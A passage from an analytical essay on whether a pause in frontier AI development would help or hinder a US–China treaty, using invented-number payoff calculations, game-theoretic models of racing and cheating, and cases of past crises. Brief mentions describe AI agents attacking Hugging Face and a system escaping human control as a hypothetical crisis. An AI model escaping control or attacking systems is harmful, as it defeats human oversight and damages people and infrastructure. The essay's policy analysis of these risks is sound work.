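Every inducement has to compete with the hope of winning the race. The American aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in MacCarthy's (2026) *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. MacCarthy hopes that the talks can offer both countries a way out of that contest. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to promote American AI worldwide and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Zartman calls parties "spoilers"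 if they prefer the status quo to anything except victory. A government that wanted dominance above all would fit this description, and a hotline or tariff cut would not change its mind.

China and the United States may want somewhat different things from AI. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies were mostly running several different AI races, and that only some of them talked about artificial general intelligence. Differences like this often make trades possible, since each side can give up what it values less. In this case, China might give up less than the United States by halting frontier AI development, and the United States would then want something in return.

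A rough calculation shows how inducements and fear might work together. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1,000 to either country, losing it is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each of them 2,000. If *p* is a country's estimate of its chance of winning without a catastrophe, and *r* is its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth

1,000*p*(1 − *r*) − 2,000*r*

Suppose also that an agreement would remove the risk, that the United States puts its chance of winning at 70%, and that China puts its own at 50%. (The two add up to more than 100% because both are confident.) All these numbers are invented. Each country would prefer an agreement if it thought the risk of catastrophe was at least:

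| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with no other benefits | 26% | 20% |
| Agreement with inducements worth 200 to each country | 19% | 12% |

Good inducements therefore lower the perceived risk at which the two governments would accept a deal, but neither would accept this one if it thought the race was safe. Doubts about winning have a larger effect. If the United States put its chance of winning at 30% instead of 70%, it would accept the agreement with inducements at a perceived risk of only about 4%. Evidence that rivals can copy any lead within months might make a treaty more attractive to Washington than anything Beijing could offer would.

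## Would an AI pause remove the pressure to negotiate?

The argument that a pause would hinder a treaty has four premises:

1. Rivals make painful concessions only under pressure.
2. The pressure on the United States and China comes from the AI race.
3. A pause would remove that pressure.
4. Nothing else would take its place.

If all four premises hold, the two governments are less likely to sign a treaty during a pause than while they are racing. The argument depends on every premise, so someone who thinks each is 80% likely, independently of the others, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%.

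These premises are reconstructed from Zartman's account of comfortable deadlocks, because published critics of a pause mostly worry about other things, such as cheating or America losing its lead.

### Does the race push governments to negotiate?

Rivals have sometimes reached agreements without much pain, as they did over Antarctica, but they had to give up little. A halt to frontier AI would require large sacrifices, especially from the country in the lead, so governments would probably need some pressure to accept one.

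It is less clear that the race creates this pressure. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that two "barely controlled" AI races were under way, one between companies and one between superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. Six months later, the two superpowers have a channel for reporting incidents but still no limits on frontier AI. Perhaps the race doesn't hurt enough yet, but if racing produces serious talks about limits, it has been slow to do so.

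In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) blame the AI race for the lack of progress. In their view, the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and China can't accept outside access to its models' weights and training processes. They wrote in March that competition had brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill. That claim is now too strong, given the contacts since September, but they may still be right that the race makes each government less willing to accept limits. A pause would weaken that obstacle, though China might be no more willing to accept inspectors than before.

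A pause would affect some pressures to negotiate more than others. A government might want a deal because the race is expensive now, because it doubts that it can win, or because it fears where the race will lead. A pause would immediately cut the expense. It would not make superintelligence any safer to build, so a government that feared where the race would lead would still have reason to fear that it would resume.

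Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this fear directly. In their game, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing is faster, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built, which harms both countries equally. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the game a safe loss is worth 0. The model expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these results:

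| Harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| More than 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle range, each country would pause if the other did but race if the other raced. Both would therefore want better ways to check on each other, which they could negotiate during a pause. The lower threshold also depends on how much the winner takes. If a safe loser still got 0.3, countries would be willing to keep a mutual pause once the harm reached about 0.8, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI could make a pause easier to sustain.

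Countries choose only once in this game, so it can't show whether their fear would last through years of talks. Fear might fade if no alarming new AI model appeared. Roussel and colleagues accept that what governments believe matters more than the true risk, and they argue that concern has been rising since 2023. Their evidence includes opinion polls, statements by researchers, new government safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI. But President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so the trend in government policy is less steady than they suggest. Two of the team's seven members also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

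Even during a pause on training, people would go on using existing models, which could still cause accidents or help criminals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI had already trained.

### What would a pause take away?

The drift argument focuses on the burden of the race and tends to leave out the hope of winning it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose a government can settle now, which is worth 20, or hold out for another year. Holding out is worth 100 times the government's chance of winning the race, minus the burden of racing for those 12 months.

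| Situation | Chance of winning | Cost per month | Value of holding out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 30% | 2 | 30 − 24 = 6 | Settle |
| Verified pause | 10% | 0.5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Settle |
| Leaky pause | 30% | 0.5 | 30 − 6 = 24 | Hold out |

Both pauses make waiting much less painful for the government. The verified pause also removes most of its hope of winning, so it still prefers to settle. Under the leaky pause, the government thinks it can keep making progress in secret or through loopholes, so it can comfortably wait for a victory it still expects.

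With these numbers, a pause doesn't have to be perfect to make settling the better choice. Once the cost has fallen to 0.5 a month, holding out beats settling only if the chance of winning is above 26%, so a pause that cut the chance from 30% to 25% would be enough. The result would be different if the government started out more confident, or if the prize were larger.

The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that rivals normally cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, and that this is why nuclear deterrence held during the Cold War. Whoever reached superintelligence first might win so decisively that they would have no future dealings to protect. This is a good reason to expect a stronger temptation to cheat than in past arms agreements. It is weaker as proof that a pause is impossible, because a cheater who would probably be caught before winning would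 still have to deal with their rival.

#### How leaky would a pause be?

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to stop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

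Research is harder to stop. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so this research would be illegal but hard to detect.

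Scher gives two reasons why the leak might still be slow. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and testing them properly takes more chips. Most researchers and investors would also avoid work that could send them to prison. He guesses, speculatively, that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That estimate could be too low if AI systems do most of the research by then, since AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

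He lists 28 measures that could help, from rewards for whistleblowers to resident auditors and automated checks of companies' code, though some are not ready to use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reached a similar conclusion about how to monitor chips. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but most of the more discreet technical methods need years of research.

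So a pause that governments arranged in a hurry would probably be either intrusive or easy to evade. If they refused to let inspectors in, they could end up with the arrangement that weakens talks most, in which each side loses little by waiting and still hopes to win. This is a stronger reason to prepare verification early than to avoid a pause.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning under the inspections it proposes, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader of its blog objected that slowing the United States down would benefit China even if the secret project failed. A country that values its rival's delay benefits from the pause itself, so it may be in no hurry to replace the pause with a more demanding treaty.

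#### What if the pause protects somebody's lead?

A verified pause can also leave the leading country with too little reason to settle. Suppose the pause preserves a lead worth 20 to the leader. Holding out is then worth 10 − 6 + 20 = 24, and the leader prefers the pause to a settlement worth 20. The follower gets no such benefit and would still rather settle. This resembles Cyprus, where the side that could tolerate the status quo voted against the settlement.

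The lead has this effect only if the treaty would take it away. If the treaty protected the lead too, settling would be worth 40 to the leader, and it would sign. But the follower might then refuse, as Pakistan has refused to discuss a ban on new fissile material that leaves India's larger stockpile in place. The negotiators would have to find terms that gave the follower something and still left the leader better off signing.

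The follower may also suspect a trap from the start. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause in June 2026, critics accused it of trying to preserve its own advantage, according to the commentary *What If Anthropic Is Right?* A Chinese official could accuse the United States of the same thing.

The calculation has so far held the value of a settlement at 20. This is unfair to supporters of a pause, whose main diplomatic argument is that extra time would produce a better treaty. If inspectors and lawyers used the pause to design a treaty worth 25, a government would do better to settle than to hold out, even under the leaky pause, where holding out is worth 24. Whether a pause helps therefore depends partly on whether anyone uses it to design a better treaty.

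### Would growing computing power create new pressure?

A pause might become uncomfortable again by itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026) studies a pause in which two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The more chips a country has, the faster it could advance if it cheated, so its rival has less and less time to react, even though neither country's models are getting better.

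In the main example, a follower starts six months behind the leader, and computing power doubles every six months. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader, which at first account for 81% of its progress. Because the leader has stopped, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. If it waited a year before cheating, it would have four times as many chips and would need only 8.6 months.

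To find out how long both countries would want to keep the pause, Gan assigns each of them the same payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5, minus the cost of inspections |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival races | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, it ends up in an ordinary race and gets 1.0. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from honest cooperation once *p* reaches about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, but they have to work faster as the window closes, which costs more. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

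| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of sufficient inspections to each country | Gain over racing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Beyond that point, inspections strict enough to deter cheating cost more than the pause is worth. The date is very sensitive to the assumptions, as Gan's variations show:

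| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

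The safety research helps because it makes cooperation less risky, and so more valuable compared with cheating. The figure of 31.8 months comes from a planned pause of 36 months. After 31.8 months, too little of the pause would remain for a cheat to catch up before its rival restarted on schedule.

The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs and a cost of inspections that Gan chose for illustration, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. The model also treats overtaking the frozen leader as a decisive success, although in the same scenario the leader could restart on schedule and still be first to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If a temporary lead isn't worth much, cheating is less tempting and the window matters less. The direction of the result is more believable than the figure, because the same lead gives less time as long as chips accumulate.

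#### Pressure to sign and pressure to leave

Gan's model can be used to estimate how the shrinking window would affect treaty talks, though Gan doesn't address that question. A treaty that halved the cost of inspections, perhaps by giving inspectors better access, would save each country 0.43 at the start of the pause. After 18 months it would save 0.73, because the countries would by then need much more inspection. At least in this model, the value of agreeing rises as the pause goes on, and this replaces the pressure of the race.

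The same change also makes leaving the pause more attractive. At month 18 the pause is barely better than racing, and a small disappointment in the talks could lead either government to end it. Mutual racing is also a stable outcome throughout Gan's game, since neither country wants to wait while the other advances. The pressure would help only if the negotiators had a better agreement ready in time.

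The governments would also have to notice the pressure, because ripeness depends on what leaders believe. The gap between the two countries' models would look the same on every test while the window shrank. Intelligence officials who tracked new data centres might understand the danger, but a president who saw only unchanged benchmark scores might conclude that the pause was working well. The pause could then feel comfortable for a year and collapse quickly once somebody raised the alarm.

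If the two countries also stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay constant, at somewhat more than 12 months. The pause would be safer, but the new source of pressure would be gone, and the governments could stay in the pause indefinitely. An agreement can't fully avoid this trade-off, because making a pause safer also makes it more comfortable.

The Kokotajlo interview describes a compromise in which each country could go on building data centres, but its rival would hold switches that could disable the new chips if the deal broke down. Alternatively, the United States could build in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, where the other side could destroy the chips without starting a world war. Building more chips would then do less to prepare either country for a race, because both would expect to lose them if the deal broke down.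 But a government would have to trust that its rival couldn't use the switches for blackmail, and few governments would want an adversary to be able to disable hardware that hospitals and banks also used.

#### When the threat to restart isn't believable

An AI pause could keep pressure on the negotiators, as Zartman thinks a truce can, only if the threat to restart the race were believable. Gan finds that it might not be. In one version of the model, governments accept the scenario's estimate that a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than race too, so it couldn't deter its rival by threatening to restart.

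In a version of the model where safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, the threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the countries can sustain the pause until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the governments most convinced of the danger have the weakest threat. An agreement between them would need another penalty for cheating, such as sanctions or sabotage.

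### Could a crisis do more than a pause?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to accept serious coordination on AI only when doing nothing becomes too damaging. A crisis could have that effect, for example if AI failures froze financial markets or a system escaped human control. In an emergency, leaders have to decide quickly, fewer people can block them, and measures that seemed impossible can look necessary. If they are right, a pause that prevented such a crisis would also prevent the pressure for a treaty, which is the harshest version of the drift argument.

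They compare three past crises. After the financial crash of 2007–08, governments worked through the G20, set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Every major economy had suffered at once, experts understood what had gone wrong, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed how it handles cyber emergencies, but the attack led to little new international governance.

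COVID-19 was far worse than WannaCry but led to surprisingly little. Governments blamed one another, competed for vaccines and argued about the evidence, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore say that a crisis doesn't guarantee lasting rules. They think it is most likely to lead to them if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, and respected experts and suitable institutions are already in place.

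An AI crisis could easily fail these tests. For example, China could treat the Hugging Face attack as a purely American failure. A crisis might even speed up the race if each government decided it needed better AI to defend itself.

The historical cases are also few and selected, and none of them led governments to give up the technology involved. Banks kept lending after 2008, under tighter rules. The cases are therefore more encouraging for a limited agreement on testing or incident response than for a halt to frontier AI.

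The main objection is that nobody might recover from the crisis. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system, and that researchers can't reliably predict when models will become dangerous. Waiting for a crisis means hoping for one that is bad enough to change minds but can still be undone.

Suppose that five more years of racing bring a 40% chance of a major AI crisis, and that one recoverable crisis in three leads to a treaty. These figures are invented too. What waiting achieves depends on how many crises are irreversible:

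| Share of crises that are irreversible | Chance of a treaty after a crisis | Chance of an irreversible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.7% | 2% |
| 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 20% |

If nearly all crises are recoverable, someone who cares only about getting a treaty might consider the odds good. If a quarter are unrecoverable, waiting is as likely to end in catastrophe as in a treaty. Nobody knows the true share of unrecoverable crises, and it probably rises as AI gets more capable. The calculation also ignores the damage a recoverable crisis would do. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, but they advise preparing for one, which governments can do whether or not they pause.

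Part of that advice supports a pause. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, and they think calm periods are good for this work because states can agree on language and general obligations without committing money or settling the hardest disputes. For example, negotiators had an amendment to the Montreal Protocol ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. Low pressure may therefore help with drafting even if it hinders signing. States would still have to agree on enforcement and how to share the burdens, the issues on which an AI treaty is most likely to fail.

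A pause could do the most harm to a treaty just after a crisis. Frightened governments might announce a halt within days, which would calm the public while officials were still working out what had happened. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the opportunity passes as attention shifts, and the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests similarly reduced public demand for a complete ban. Governments could reduce this risk by signing the outline of a treaty together with the emergency pause, but only if somebody had already written it.

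### Which kinds of pause would keep governments negotiating?

The table compares four designs. Its judgements are inferences from the holding-out calculation and Gan's model, because no study has measured the effect of an AI pause on treaty talks.

| Kind of pause | Cost of going without a treaty | Hope of winning the race | Likely effect on talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Rises for the country that pauses | Rises for its rival | The rival can wait |
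| Mutual but unverified | Falls for both | Stays fairly high | Both can wait, and either may cheat |
| Mutual, verified and open-ended | Falls, then rises if chips accumulate | Falls for both | Drift is likely if the pause is stable or favours one side |
| Mutual, verified and expiring | Falls until the end date approaches | Falls, then recovers if both prepare to restart | Most of the bargaining comes late |

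A unilateral pause puts pressure to settle on the country that pauses, not on its rival. In the holding-out calculation, suppose the pause raises the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 50% while the rival's costs stay at 2 a month. Holding out is then worth 50 − 24 = 26 to the rival, more than the 20 from settling. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern when one country is far ahead. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both follow the same policy, then under their formulas it is rational for the leader to pause whatever the follower does, but the follower keeps racing unless the harm from losing control is at least 3.9 times the value of a safe win.

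A leader might still pause alone for safety. In Gan's main scenario, the leader can stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and if it spends that year on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. This large benefit doesn't require the rival's agreement, but the leader would return to the race with its lead gone and less to offer in negotiations.

AI companies aren't proposing to stop alone. Anthropic said in a statement on 4 June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. EM360Tech reported that the company wanted several leading developers in several countries to take part, with clear conditions for when a pause starts and ends and who checks it. Negotiators would have to settle much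 of a treaty to agree on those conditions, so the pressure to negotiate would have to come before the pause.

The most detailed plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also puts the agreement first. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Because the pause begins six years after the agreement, it can't remove the pressure to reach one and could only weaken the pressure to improve it later. The plan therefore avoids the drift argument, but it needs an explanation of why the two governments would agree in 2029, while they are still racing.

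If a mutual pause did come first, a short one would have an advantage besides the deadline. On Gan's figures, if the pause lasted just under 12 months, even a follower that started cheating on the first day couldn't catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The follower could still gain ground, but the leader would be reasonably safe from being overtaken even if inspectors noticed nothing. A short pause would therefore suit governments that wanted to start before they had good inspections.

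Repeated extensions would erode this protection. If both countries expected to renew the pause every year, a country that cheated could plan on having several years, and each renewal would make the deadline less believable. Governments could accept simple inspections for the first year and refuse to renew the pause without stricter ones. Negotiators would then have a specific task to finish by the deadline, and any renewed pause would at least be harder to cheat on than the last.

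A longer fixed term could outlast the response window. Finke's plan would set its main deadline after five years, more than three years after cooperation breaks down in Gan's main example. Finke's limit applies to the size of training runs, so better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI, and some of the pressure from the race would remain. This continued progress might keep the governments talking, but it would also give each of them more reason to hope it could still win.
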